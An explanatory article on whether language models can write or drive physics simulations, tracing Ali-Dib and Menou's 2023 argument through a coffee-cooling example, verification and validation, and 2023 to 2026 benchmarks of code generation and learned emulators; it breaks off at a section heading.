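# Can language models simulate the physical world? Code generation, physics knowledge and what they mean for AI safety

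## The argument, and the terms it needs

A computer simulation of a physical system starts from a description of the system's state and applies rules, step by step, to calculate later states. Astronomers use simulations to follow planetary orbits over periods too long to observe, and engineers use them when a real test would be too slow, too expensive or too dangerous. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, mentions a fire spreading through a high-rise building and the failure of a nuclear power plant's containment building, neither of which anyone can test at full scale.

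Writing a simulation has usually required someone who knows both physics and programming. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, including physics textbooks and program code. This raises the questions of whether they can combine the two to write simulations, and what would follow if they could.

Ali-Dib and Menou, astrophysicists at New York University Abu Dhabi and the University of Toronto, took up this question early in *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs* (2023). They observed that the language models of the time could solve some textbook physics problems at undergraduate to graduate level and were good at coding. Combining the two abilities, they wrote, "could one day enable AI systems to simulate and predict the physical world." The claim is modest and sets no date. In their own test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading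 model, produced no fully satisfactory program. On safety, they added that an AI agent (a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a compiler or a file system) might act on better information if it could simulate the world first.

Menou still treated the question as open in a talk the following year, *A path towards an AI Physicist?* (2024), which reviewed arguments for and against language models reaching expert level. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) similarly argues that agents could speed up discovery in physics, provided that researchers address the agents' current weaknesses in rigorous reasoning, physical grounding and reliability.

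### Five premises

Ali-Dib and Menou do not set their argument out in steps. But the word "combining" covers a lot of ground, and so does a small "thus" in the safety remark, where they speak of an ability to "reliably simulate and thus predict" the physical world. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Language models can write correct code for a given numerical method.
2. They can tell when code runs but computes the wrong thing.
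3. They can choose the right physics when nobody specifies it.
4. A correct calculation predicts the real system.
5. Better prediction lets an agent or a person act more effectively.

Knowing physics and knowing how to code don't automatically give a model the first three. *Evaluating the performance of large language models for geometry* (2025) found that most of the models it compared wrote input files for an engineering simulator with 78 to 88 per cent success on two standard cases, a simple bar and a wheel with its axle. The forum post *AI is bad at physics* describes a much harder test from Peking University, in which agents had to reproduce the numerical results of experimental physics papers. The agents easily answered questions about the papers' methods, but they reproduced none of the papers' results in full because they kept making small errors in the data analysis and the simulations.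 The tasks differ too much for the two figures to be compared directly, but the second test shows that a system can have both the knowledge and the coding ability and still not reach the right answer.

If each of the first four premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

A physicist who names the equations and inspects the output supplies the second and third premises, so a model that merely writes good code is already useful. An agent working alone has to supply both premises itself. Non-experts who use these models fall between the two cases. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) describes tools such as LangSim, from the Max Planck Institute, which lets people set up simulations of atoms in ordinary language, and credits such systems with lowering the barrier for non-experts. This is the fifth premise applied to people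 rather than agents. But the people with the least expertise, who gain the most from the lower barrier, are also the least able to notice when a program has the wrong physics in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* draws a related distinction between two senses of "computer simulation". The narrow sense is the running of a particular algorithm on a particular machine. The broad sense also includes choosing the model, interpreting the output and justifying what one infers from it. The first premise concerns simulation in the narrow sense, but the 2023 claim is interesting because of the broad sense. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who writes that the results of simulation in this broad sense "are not automatically reliable."

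### A cup of coffee

The vocabulary for all this fits into one small example. A cup of coffee stands on a desk at 90 degrees Celsius, in a room at 20. The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment, and here a single number will do, the temperature T. The *governing equation* describes how the state changes:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - 20)$$

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes, in degrees per minute. On the right, T − 20 is how much hotter the coffee is than the room, so very hot coffee cools fast and lukewarm coffee slowly. The constant k determines how fast the coffee cools at a given temperature difference, and combines the effects of the cup's material and shape, the amount of liquid and the movement of the air. With k = 0.05 per minute, coffee that is 70 degrees hotter than the room initially loses 3.5 degrees a minute.

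The *initial condition* is the state at the start, 90 degrees. *Boundary conditions* are whatever the surroundings impose at the edges of the region simulated. The steady 20 degrees of the room plays that part here, although strictly an equation with one temperature for the whole cup has no edges; a program that followed the temperature from point to point inside the coffee would need one rule for the wall and another for the surface. Ali-Dib and Menou print a short program of this more detailed kind, for something diffusing along a line. It fixes a starting profile, lets nothing flow out at either end, moves forward in steps of a thousandth of a time unit and stops after a thousand of them. (As printed, it also uses the solver a few lines before creating it, so Python would halt with an error message. That is the harmless sort of mistake, since nobody can miss it.)

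The coffee equation has an exact solution,

$$T = 20 + 70\,e^{-kt}$$

which gives 62.5 degrees after ten minutes. Most equations that researchers care about have no such formula, and then a *solver* has to take over, a program that finds approximate numerical solutions. The simplest method pretends that the rate of cooling stays constant over a short *time step*, say one minute, and then works out the rate afresh. In the first minute the coffee loses 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 degrees and stands at 86.5. It is now 66.5 degrees hotter than the room, so in the second minute it loses 3.325 degrees and stands at 83.175. Ten such steps end at 61.9 degrees. The result comes out slightly too cold because real coffee already cools a little more slowly at the end of each minute than at the beginning, and the method ignores this. Steps of half a minute give 62.2 and cut the error roughly in half.

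*Verification* means checking that the program correctly solves the intended equations. Comparing 61.9 with 62.5 is a small example. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from NAFEMS (an association for engineering simulation) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, divides verification into two parts. The first is checking that the code is right. If a programmer types 20 − T instead of T − 20, the simulated coffee heats up instead of cooling. The second is checking that the approximation is fine enough. A program can run without an error message and still give a badly wrong answer. With a single thirty-minute step, for example, the method multiplies the opening rate of 3.5 degrees a minute by thirty, subtracts 105 degrees and leaves the coffee at minus 15 in a warm room. The second premise requires a language model to catch such errors, and most wrong answers look less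 absurd than this one.

*Validation* means checking against measurements that the equations and their inputs describe the real system well enough for the purpose. Verification doesn't need those measurements. NAFEMS's *Verification and Validation* sums up verification as "did we solve the equations right?" and validation as "did we solve the right equations?" Usage varies a little, and Oberkampf and colleagues limit validation to measuring how much the model and the measurements disagree. They treat whether the model is good enough as a separate decision, though someone has to make it either way.

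Suppose, then, that the true k for this cup is 0.05 and the program uses 0.06, a value 20 per cent too high. Solved exactly, the equation now gives 58.4 degrees after ten minutes. That is about four degrees off, some seven times the error of the crude one-minute steps. Shorter steps can shrink the solver's error as far as anyone likes, and they leave this one exactly where it was. A wrong input can matter more than a wrong calculation. (It need not, as the coffee at minus 15 shows.)

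An error of 20 per cent in k is easy to make. Kurzweg (2017), in *Cooling of a Cup of Coffee*, heated water in a microwave oven, tracked its temperature with a meat probe, and fitted a k of about 0.045 per minute. *Measurement of the Newton's cooling law time-constant by Arduino* (2021), a classroom experiment with a cheap hobbyist circuit board, found a k equivalent to about 0.058 per minute, with a stated uncertainty of roughly 0.1 per cent. The second value is more than a quarter higher than the first, but both may well be right, because they come from different vessels in different rooms. For coffee that starts at 90 degrees, the two values give 64.5 and 59.3 degrees after ten minutes. Using the second value for the first cup would therefore give the wrong temperature, however precisely that value was measured. A language model that uses a typical k from its training text risks the same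 error until somebody measures the cup in question.

The equation itself can also be wrong, and then no value of k will make it fit. *A New Perspective on Newton's Law of Cooling* (2018) compares measurements of 300 millilitres of hot water with temperatures calculated from the standard equation. The water was at 81 degrees after five minutes, when the equation gave 84.6, and at 45 degrees after thirty-five minutes, when the equation gave 39.1. A larger k would bring the early figures closer to the measurements but move the late ones further away. The equation fails partly because k is not really constant, since air rises faster off a hotter surface and carries heat away more efficiently.

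Marzzacco and Pepin (2019), in the teachers' magazine *Chem 13 News*, describe a case where measurement exposed a wrong choice of physics. Marzzacco, a retired chemist, had earlier treated the cooling of an insulated cup as pure conduction of heat through the wall. This tacitly assumes that the outside of the wall is at room temperature, but a hot cup feels warm on the outside. Pepin's science fair project revealed the mistake. Their article calculates the cooling in the same one-minute steps as above, starting from 90 degrees in a room at 24. The calculated cup loses 7.4 degrees in the first minute and continues to cool far faster than the real one. The arithmetic is correct, and the inputs don't explain the mismatch, because the two had already used the lowest published figure for how well the plastic conducts heat, and any higher figure would have made the fit worse. When they pointed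 a fan at the cup, it cooled faster, as it should if air has to carry heat away from a warm outer wall.

However, agreement with a thermometer is weaker evidence than it looks. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that several errors can cancel, making a model seem validated. In the coffee example, suppose the program takes two five-minute steps and uses a k of 0.0442, nearly 12 per cent too low. The low k offsets the extra cooling caused by the long steps, so the program prints the correct answer, 62.5 degrees. With more accurate one-minute steps and the same k, it prints 64.5, which is wrong. NAFEMS and ASME also advise keeping experimental results from modellers until they have finished their own calculation, because people who have seen the results tend to tune the model to match them, and a model tuned this way may only mimic the data it was tuned to.

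### Which world

"Simulate the physical world" can mean at least three things. The first is simulating one bounded system, such as a cup, a bridge or a satellite, under stated conditions. The second is using the same model to simulate many kinds of system, such as orbits, stars and fluids. Ali-Dib and Menou's problems cover that sort of range. The third is simulating everything that is relevant to a plan.

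The difference between the last of these and the other two is larger than it may seem. An assistant who has to hand a colleague coffee at 60 degrees can calculate that the cup will reach that temperature after about eleven minutes. It would also help to know when the colleague's meeting ends and whether anybody is about to open a window, which would change the room temperature of 20 degrees used in the equation. The equation can't predict either event, even though people and windows are made of atoms and obey the same laws as coffee. *The Scientist and the Simulator*, a Latent Space newsletter essay, accepts that everything follows from fundamental laws given enough computation, but adds that this is less helpful for simulation than one would like.

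The 2023 argument is interesting even if it holds only for the first two senses. A system that could reliably simulate one bounded thing after another, with nobody checking, would change how science and engineering are done, and a dangerous or protective plan may depend on just one bounded system. The strongest conclusions about safety, in which an agent foresees the results of its actions and chooses accordingly, need something closer to the third sense, because those results depend partly on how other people react. Oberkampf and colleagues doubted that anyone could meaningfully assess the predictive accuracy of models of that kind, such as models of national economies or military conflicts, except very close to the data used to calibrate them. Their doubt was about how to check such models, so a better programmer, human or artificial, does not remove it.

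## Three ways a language model can predict a physical system

A language model has three ways to predict how warm a cup of coffee will be after ten minutes. It can state a temperature directly, as it would answer a factual question. It can write a short program that uses the cooling equation, run it and read off the result. Or it can pass the details of the cup to a *learned emulator*, a neural network that has been trained on many simulated or measured cups and returns a temperature without solving the equation.

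All three methods might give 62.5 degrees, but each represents the physics in a different place. That affects how errors grow, what an outsider can check and how much work it takes to make a prediction for a second cup. Ali-Dib and Menou's argument was about programs. Much of the evidence available to sceptics comes from tests of direct answers, and it doesn't necessarily apply to programs.

### Stating the outcome directly

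A language model that states an outcome draws on billions of numerical weights fixed during training. No single weight holds the cooling constant k, so nobody can look it up and correct it. The model may write out reasoning before it answers, which a reader can check, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Asking about a second cup requires running the model again. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so asking about the same cup twice may give two different temperatures.

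Predicting something that unfolds over time is harder, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 predicted a single step. The test used 2,954 of the 76,369 state transitions recorded from 31 small text games, each built around a piece of everyday or school science. GPT-4 received a complete description of the game's state and an action, such as turning on a tap. It then had to write out the next state, in this case one where the tap is running and the cup in the sink has water in it.

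When something in the game changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly in at most 59.9 per cent of cases, even with rules written by a human expert. Without any rules, the figure was 54.1 per cent. GPT-4 predicted the immediate effect of an action better (up to 77.1 per cent) than how the surroundings then changed on their own (up to 49.7 per cent). These later changes most resemble physics, since the cup fills or cools without anybody touching it. Many of the errors involved properties that require arithmetic, such as temperature.

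Four of the paper's authors tried the task on five of the games and averaged 80 per cent, against 49 per cent for GPT-4. They had picked the games on which GPT-4 did worst, so the gap is wider than it would be on a representative sample, but their scores show that the task was feasible.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong, the chance of a correct result after n steps is p to the power of n. Wang and colleagues estimate that this chance is less than 1 per cent for GPT-4 after ten steps. To have a 90 per cent chance of a correct result, a model would need about 99 per cent accuracy per step over ten steps, and about 99.99 per cent over the thousand steps of Ali-Dib and Menou's diffusion program.

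This rule is too pessimistic for some physical systems. If a prediction for the coffee is one degree too warm, the error shrinks to 0.6 degrees after ten one-minute steps, because warmer coffee cools faster. In other systems, such as the weather, small errors grow. A solver also carries errors from one step to the next, but its user can reduce them by shortening the step, whereas direct prediction by a language model has no equivalent setting.

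GPT-4 is an old model, so its 59.9 per cent is a poor guide to what a model of late 2026 would score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that predict the responses of computer environments such as terminals and apps, still cites the 2024 result as evidence that off-the-shelf models are unreliable simulators. It also cites newer work in which further training made the predictions much more faithful. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) found that agents running on GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when they described the game's rules in words than when they had to maintain a program that encoded them. The agents that used words could still run small scripts.

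Language models' grasp of physics seems to have improved unevenly. Most of the ten models in *PhySimCode* (2026) scored above 4.5 out of 5 at stating physical laws, but the best score at inferring the laws from a video was 2.47, by GPT-5 Mini. That model is well behind the current best models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Even a model that got nearly every step right would not necessarily have learned the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planetary orbits, where the law is Newton's. They simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of planet positions. On these they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters. On solar systems it had never met, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, which means that they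 accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. (The network placed planets on a grid whose cells were about two million kilometres wide, more than five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The score is excellent, but nobody should steer a probe by it.)

The researchers then trained the network a little further, so that it would output the force on each planet instead of the position. Newton's law says that this force is

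$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the two m's are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A second program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems it found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the distance plays no part at all. For another sample it found a different formula, and after five samples it had five formulas, none of them Newton's. The search itself was not to blame, because when the researchers applied it to a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as input, it found Newton's law every time.

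The orbit network is a limited stand-in for a chatbot. It was trained only on orbits, whereas a chatbot's training data includes physics textbooks, and a chatbot can write down Newton's law. The network is a learned emulator, although it learned the way language models do, by predicting what comes next. Vafa and colleagues also mention an earlier study that recovered the law of gravity from a neural network, with Newton's laws of motion built into the design. Their own result is still a good reason not to infer from even very accurate predictions that a model has learned the law.

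An early way around the problem was to have other software simulate the situation and let the language model answer using the result. *Mind's Eye* (2022) links a language model to MuJoCo, a physics engine (a ready-made program that simulates moving and colliding bodies), and tests it on a set of physics questions called UTOPIA. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) applies a similar idea. It labels patterns in a simulation's raw output and finds that language models reason better about physics when they have these labels.

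### Writing or driving a solver

A reader can inspect the physics in a program. In the coffee program, one line contains the cooling equation, another the value of k and a third the time step, and the reader can change any of them and run the program again. Once the language model has written the program, it can be run for a second cup without the model, and the same inputs normally give the same answer. Simulating the coffee can take a fraction of a second, while simulating the air around a car can take an enormous amount of computing.

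*SciML Agents: Write the Solver, Not the Solution* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) favors this approach over training a network to predict the answers, because numerical analysts have spent decades building reliable solvers that a language model can use. The model still has to choose a suitable solver, and a bad choice can ruin the result.

In the coffee example, with time steps of an hour, the simple method from the previous section multiplies the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's by 1 − 0.05 × 60 = −2 at each step. The coffee therefore goes from 90 degrees to −120, then to 300, and swings further every hour. This method is *explicit*, because it calculates the next state directly from the present one. An *implicit* method has to solve an equation for the next state, which takes more computation per step. For the coffee, it gives 37.5 degrees after the first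 hour. That is far from the exact answer of 23.5, but the error doesn't grow with each step. Analysts call a problem *stiff* when one part of it changes so much faster than the rest that an explicit method must take tiny steps to stay stable. A thin metal spoon in the cup would make the problem stiff, since it warms up within seconds while the coffee takes an hour to cool.

Gaonkar and colleagues first tested whether models could recognise non-stiff equations disguised as stiff ones. They wrote equations with large coefficients, which usually suggest stiffness, but chose them so that the large terms cancel. A term such as 5,000 × (arcsin(sin t) − t) is zero for small t. One version of the prompt asked only for the right type of solver. The guided version also told the model to simplify the equation first and gave it numerical thresholds for stiffness. On the equations disguised with trigonometry,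 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 21.7 per cent of cases without guidance and in all of them with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 100 per cent with either prompt once it was allowed to reason at length.

None of the equations in this test was actually stiff, so a model that always answered "explicit" would have got full marks. The test shows whether a model is misled by a disguise, but not whether it would recognise a stiff equation.

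A second test covered the whole task. The model was given a problem in words, such as a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and had to work out the equation and write a program to solve it. GPT-4.1 generated the problems, and the researchers kept 1,000 whose reference program agreed with an exact formula to within 1 per cent. They set aside 100 of these for testing. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote programs that ran in 21 per cent of cases, and fewer than half of those gave the right answer. After training on the other 900 problems, all of its programs ran and 87 per cent were right, but the remaining 13 per cent gave wrong answers without any error message. Newer reasoning models came close to 100 per cent with a good prompt and no extra training. The researchers describe the problems as simple, and none strictly needed a solver because each has an exact formula.

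*ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Coding Agent Is Good As World Simulator*) uses a language model to operate an existing physics engine, Chrono. One agent turns a request into a written plan, which the user can correct. A second writes a program for the engine. A third describes the resulting video, and a fourth compares that description with the plan and with automatic checks for objects that jump, keep sinking or never settle. If something is wrong, the second agent repairs the program and the engine runs it again. The paper compares the results with those of video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which are the visual counterpart of a direct answer because they produce frames without any explicit record of positions or forces.

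On 80 scenes from a benchmark of physical realism, 82.5 per cent of the system's videos both showed the right objects and events and behaved correctly. The best of ten video generators, Pika, scored 52.5 per cent, and the average was 29 per cent. The gap probably overstates the advantage of code. The researchers left out two categories of scene that their system couldn't handle, one of them human and animal motion. Their system could also repair its work before scoring, while they scored the video generators on clips already published with the benchmark, from models that are no longer the newest. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same family of models as the system's own reviewer, as the researchers point out.

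A judge that watches videos also can't measure a force or check that energy stays constant. The 82.5 per cent therefore means that the scenes looked right, which is enough for a film but not for designing a bridge. The comparison may even be unfair to code, because those numbers can be read from a program's records but not from a video.

The results also depend on how the system was prepared. *VisPhyWorld* (2026) reports that language models could reliably write simulation code only for fairly simple rigid-body scenes. With a large engine such as Unreal, they failed to produce a stable video within a few attempts unless a person helped.

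Code and video generation can also be combined. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program written by a coding agent tracks what is happening in the scene, and a learned video model turns this information into pictures.

### Calling a learned emulator

To build an emulator for the air around a car, engineers run a conventional solver on many car shapes, then train a network to reproduce the resulting pressures and air speeds from only the shape and the wind. The trained network can predict the flow around a new shape in one pass, but producing the training examples takes a lot of computation. *GeoPT* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single simulation in one widely used collection of cars can take 61,000 hours of processor time, or about seven years on one processor.

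Researchers at MIT and Tsinghua University developed GeoPT, which lets a network learn from fewer examples by first training it on a simplified imitation of physics. The researchers took more than 10,000 shapes of cars, aircraft and boats, scattered points around each shape and gave every point a random velocity. Each point moves in a straight line until it hits the surface, where it sticks. The network has to predict how the point's position relative to the surface changes on the way. The exercise includes no air or pressure, but the network has to learn how a shape and a direction of movement together determine what happens. Computing the paths for all 1.3 million training samples took about three days on 80 processor cores, less than a tenth of the computing that one of those car simulations can require.

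The researchers then trained the network further on about a hundred real solver runs for each task: airflow around cars and aircraft, water around ship hulls, and car crashes. Because of its earlier training, the network needed 20 to 60 per cent fewer of these runs to match the accuracy of a network trained only on the full set. The reduction was largest for ship hulls, whose shapes varied a lot. The earlier training had to include movement. A network first trained on shapes alone predicted the airflow around cars *less* accurately than one with no earlier training.

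MIT News' *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (August 2026) makes this sound easier than it is. It describes a user simply uploading a 3D model and specifying the direction and speed of a force, but somebody must first have trained the network on solver runs for the task in question. The article also describes GeoPT's simulations of light as accurate, even though the network had not trained on light beforehand. In the paper, the average error on that task was 0.090, about 7 per cent lower than the 0.097 for a network without the pre-training.

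Emulators are fast, however. Wu told MIT News that GeoPT produced detailed simulations with over 100 million points in seconds. An emulator isn't worth building for an engineer with one car to test, because training it takes far more solver runs than testing the car directly. But it can save work for someone comparing thousands of designs. If a hundred runs are enough to train the emulator, it saves runs from around the 101st design, and needing 60 per cent fewer training runs would bring that forward to the 41st. Emulators can also learn from measurements, which makes them useful for systems that nobody has good equations for.

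GeoPT predicts only steady states, such as the average flow around a car at constant speed. Because it takes no time steps, errors can't accumulate between them, but it also can't show how the flow developed. An emulator that steps forward in time, like the orbit network, bases each new prediction on its earlier ones, so errors accumulate as they do for GPT-4 in the text games.

An emulator's other weaknesses come from its training. It may fail on a shape unlike any it was trained on, and its output will look as smooth as usual. It also copies the mistakes of the solver that produced its examples. If that solver handles turbulence badly, an emulator that matches it perfectly will too, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. Reading the weights doesn't help either, for the same reason as with a language model. To check an emulator, an engineer has to run the solver on a few new cases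 or take measurements.

A language model can call an emulator like any other tool, and it can also help build one. In *AgenticSciML* (2025), several agents propose, criticise and refine designs for such networks, and their results sometimes beat a single agent's by a factor of a thousand.

### Does a simulator have to understand physics?

The orbit study supports doubts about the 2023 argument. Language models learn to continue sequences, and if a network can continue orbits almost perfectly without learning anything like gravity, a chatbot's fluent answers about physics may also rest on rules of thumb that each work only near the examples they came from. Such rules would fail in situations that nobody has seen before, which is where people most need simulations. On this view, a system without an internal grasp of physics cannot simulate the world, even if it can describe it well.

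This is a serious objection to direct answers, and to emulators that have to work outside their training data. It is much weaker against programs, because no simulation program understands the physics it computes. Vafa and colleagues generated their ten million solar systems with an ordinary program that solves a standard equation for orbits. The program applies the rule correctly because somebody wrote the rule into it. A language model can write such a program without a faithful picture of gravity in its weights, as long as it writes down the right formula, which appears many times in its training text. The solver will then apply that formula to an unknown planet exactly as it would to Mars.

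But someone must still choose the program, and in the successful examples above, people had made much of that choice in advance. The guided prompt for GPT-4.1 included an instruction to simplify the equation before judging it. ChronoAgentic had a tested physics engine, instructions that its designers had checked against more than a hundred simulations by experts, and about thirty automatic checks based on earlier failures. Even so, when it had to simulate a cork floating in water, it used a rigid transparent block in place of the water and added a formula for buoyancy. The cork bobbed convincingly, but the water couldn't react to it. The program may be good enough for predicting how the cork moves, but it can't predict the waves, however carefully it is run.

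*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) removes more of this support. Its 168 tasks come from 61 computer graphics papers and involve cloth, fluids, colliding objects and the like. The agent receives a written description, a fixed scene and its physical parameters, and must choose the physical model and write the solver itself. Half of the score depends on how well the resulting video matches the description, and half on checks of the calculated motion, such as whether mass stays constant and whether solid objects pass through each other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.7 per cent, Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7, and the other five models scored between 17 and 29. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the videos, so its two-point lead is little evidence that it is better at these tasks.

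The agents had thirty minutes per task and might do better with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working simulation for 82 per cent of the tasks and reached 60 points on 41 per cent. Half of the working simulations therefore fell short of the 60-point threshold, which Jiang and colleagues call provisional.

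## Writing the code when the method is given

### The 2023 experiment

For their 2023 test, Ali-Dib and Menou wrote 47 original problems like those doctoral students might get in a take-home exam after a graduate course. Every problem named the software to use. REBOUND calculates how bodies such as planets move under their mutual gravity, and MESA calculates the interior of a star as it ages. Dedalus solves equations for quantities that vary in space and time, in this case fluids in one dimension. SciPy is a general scientific library for Python, used here only for the Lorenz system, a well-known set of three equations with chaotic solutions. All four packages are free, popular and well documented, so GPT-4 had probably seen many examples of their use during training. The researchers hoped this familiarity would help expose any weakness in its physics.

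They distinguished four classes of problem and used them as a guide when writing their own:

- A Class I problem has a single definite answer, such as the time until an event.
- A Class II problem asks how the answer depends on something, for example how the stability of a planetary system depends on the planets' masses. Answering it may take many simulations.
- A Class III problem needs physics that the question doesn't mention. Someone who calculates a satellite's orbit has to decide whether the Moon's gravity matters.
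- A Class IV problem describes something that scientists rarely discuss or that doesn't normally occur in nature, such as electrically charged planets.

The problems named a package but often left GPT-4 to supply the planets' starting orbits, the length of the run or the point at which to stop, so it had to do more than write code for a given method. It had one attempt at each problem and couldn't run its programs or look anything up. It wrote all 47 programs in about 15 minutes, and grading them took about ten hours.

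The researchers checked every line of code for four kinds of error: physics errors, coding errors, unnecessary lines and insufficient lines. When asked to simulate a sound wave, GPT-4 made a physics error by writing the equation for diffusion, in which a disturbance spreads out and fades instead of travelling. The same program had an unnecessary line defining a quantity that it never used. In another program, GPT-4 made a coding error by calling a function named "set_initial", which Dedalus doesn't have. In a third, it wrote an insufficient line that set every limit on the length of the run to infinity, so the simulation would never have stopped.

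None of the 47 programs was fully satisfactory, although between 70 and 90 per cent of all lines had none of these errors. A typical program had 25 to 50 lines, so a 40-line program with 80 per cent of its lines correct still has eight faulty ones, and even one can do a lot of damage, as the diffusion equation shows.

The researchers also graded each solution on its essential physics, forgiving small slips. About 40 per cent passed. The pass rate was 36 per cent for REBOUND, 40 per cent for both Dedalus and MESA, and 80 per cent for SciPy. But there were far fewer SciPy problems, and GPT-4 could write out the Lorenz equations from their name alone.

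Some failures kept coming back. GPT-4 made mistakes in converting units and confused the units inside a program with physical ones. It used approximate formulas outside the range where they hold. It also chose run times and stopping conditions without any physical reason. For a simulation with Neptune in it, GPT-4 proposed a time step of half the planet's orbital period, which is much too long to follow an orbit. (The mistake was harmless, because the solver it had picked sets its own time steps.)

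The results for MESA hint at why some of this went wrong. Users often set up a MESA run with a list of named settings and no program code. GPT-4 made up settings with plausible names, such as one that would stop the run when the star began to burn carbon, and so treated a hard problem as if a single setting could solve it. But the Python programs it wrote to analyse MESA's output were usually adequate. Python is far more common than MESA's settings in a language model's training text.

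The 40 per cent figure is a judgement two people made mostly by reading the programs. Each wrote and graded the problems for two of the packages, and when they exchanged a few examples, they agreed on more than 90 per cent of the errors. They didn't systematically run the programs, but they expected most to produce no output or the wrong output. They treated their error counts as lower limits and the 47 problems as illustrative. Some failures were also hard to avoid because the models couldn't run their code. A call to a function that doesn't exist stops a program with an error message, and a model that sees the message can try something else.

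### Fifty programs for a graphics processor

By 2026, such tools had become standard. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 50 tasks in simulating fluids, deformable solids and granular materials such as sand. Some tasks covered a single operation, such as finding which parts of two moving meshes will collide, and others covered a complete simulator. The agents had to write in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do many calculations at once. They could compile, run and rewrite their programs on a real GPU for 30 minutes if the task was a single operation, or 60 minutes if it was a complete simulator.

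The researchers then ran each program on hidden inputs with different starting conditions and sometimes different shapes. To pass, most programs had to produce results close enough to those of a reference program written by human experts. Programs that solved large systems of equations instead had to satisfy the equations to a set accuracy. The agents saw none of the reference results while they worked, so they couldn't adjust their programs to match them.

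For every program that passed, the researchers also calculated

$$s = \frac{t_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{gen}}}$$

where t_ref is the time the experts' program took on the hidden input and t_gen the time the agent's program took. A value of 0.5 means that the agent's program was half as fast. Each agent had one attempt per task:

| Model | Tasks passed | Passed, s above 0.5 | Passed, s above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
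| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 66% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 28% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 38% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 34% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 52% | 34% | 14% |

The perfect scores owed a little to luck. Over three rounds of all 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 149 of 150 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 146. These near-perfect results are still strong evidence that both models can write correct code for a given numerical method. Qwen 3.8 Max's score shows that not every recent model can.

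It would be wrong to read the two experiments as a rise from 40 to 100 per cent, because the tasks in *GPUPhysBench* leave out most of what GPT-4 got wrong in 2023. The prompts state the equations, the way to divide space and time into steps, the boundary conditions and, where needed, the stopping rule. One task, for instance, asks for a solver for a large system of linear equations, Ax = b, in which x holds one unknown number for every cell of a three-dimensional grid. The prompt names the algorithm and the starting guess, and tells the agent to continue until

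$$\frac{\lVert b - Ax \rVert}{\lVert b \rVert} < \text{tolerance}$$

The amount by which x fails to satisfy the equations must be small compared with b. The prompt also warns that rounding can make the algorithm's running estimate of this amount drift from the true value. GPT-4 could hardly have chosen an arbitrary stopping condition here, because the prompt already gave a good one. A compiler would also have caught the invented functions. The 2023 experiment tested coding, physical judgement and working without tools together, whereas Sun and colleagues tested coding with tools. They note that their tasks don't test the choice of a physical model.

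Memory may also have helped the agents. The methods are well established, and the researchers built the reference programs from published code that the models may have seen in training. Sun and colleagues reply that the speed gaps show a model can't match the experts' speed just by recalling that code. That is a fair answer about speed, though familiar code may still have helped the agents get the right results, which matters more here. But it would also help a human programmer who had read the literature, and most people who want a simulation want one that uses an established method.

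Even Claude Opus 5's programs took at least twice as long to run as the reference programs on 17 of the 50 tasks. Agents came close to the experts' speed mainly on regular grids, where every cell needs the same short calculation. They did much worse when objects collide or when every cell depends on all the others. On one collision task, GPT-5.6 Sol's program passed but ran at 0.7 per cent of the reference speed.

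Often the choice of algorithm mattered more than skill with the hardware. In another task with a large system of linear equations, Claude Opus 5 used a simple technique that only rescales the equations before solving them, so information moves across the grid by roughly one cell per round of calculation. Its program was carefully tuned but still about 20 times slower than the reference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model overall, chose a *multigrid* technique, which also works on coarser versions of the grid, so information crosses it in far fewer rounds. Its program was only about three times slower than the reference.

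The experts also set a high standard. On the researchers' public test data, the experts' program for this task was nine times faster than AMGX, an established library for solving such equations on GPUs. If that ratio also holds for the hidden data, DeepSeek's program was more than twice as fast as AMGX and Claude's was less than half as fast, though either would be fast enough for many users.

When the researchers extended the time limits by half, the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5's programs exceeded 90 per cent of the reference speed rose from 22 to 34 per cent. The model had never reached the deadline under the original limits. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved. Running 20 times too slowly makes no practical difference when simulating a cup of coffee, but it may make a large simulation too expensive to run.

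### Software that models know less well

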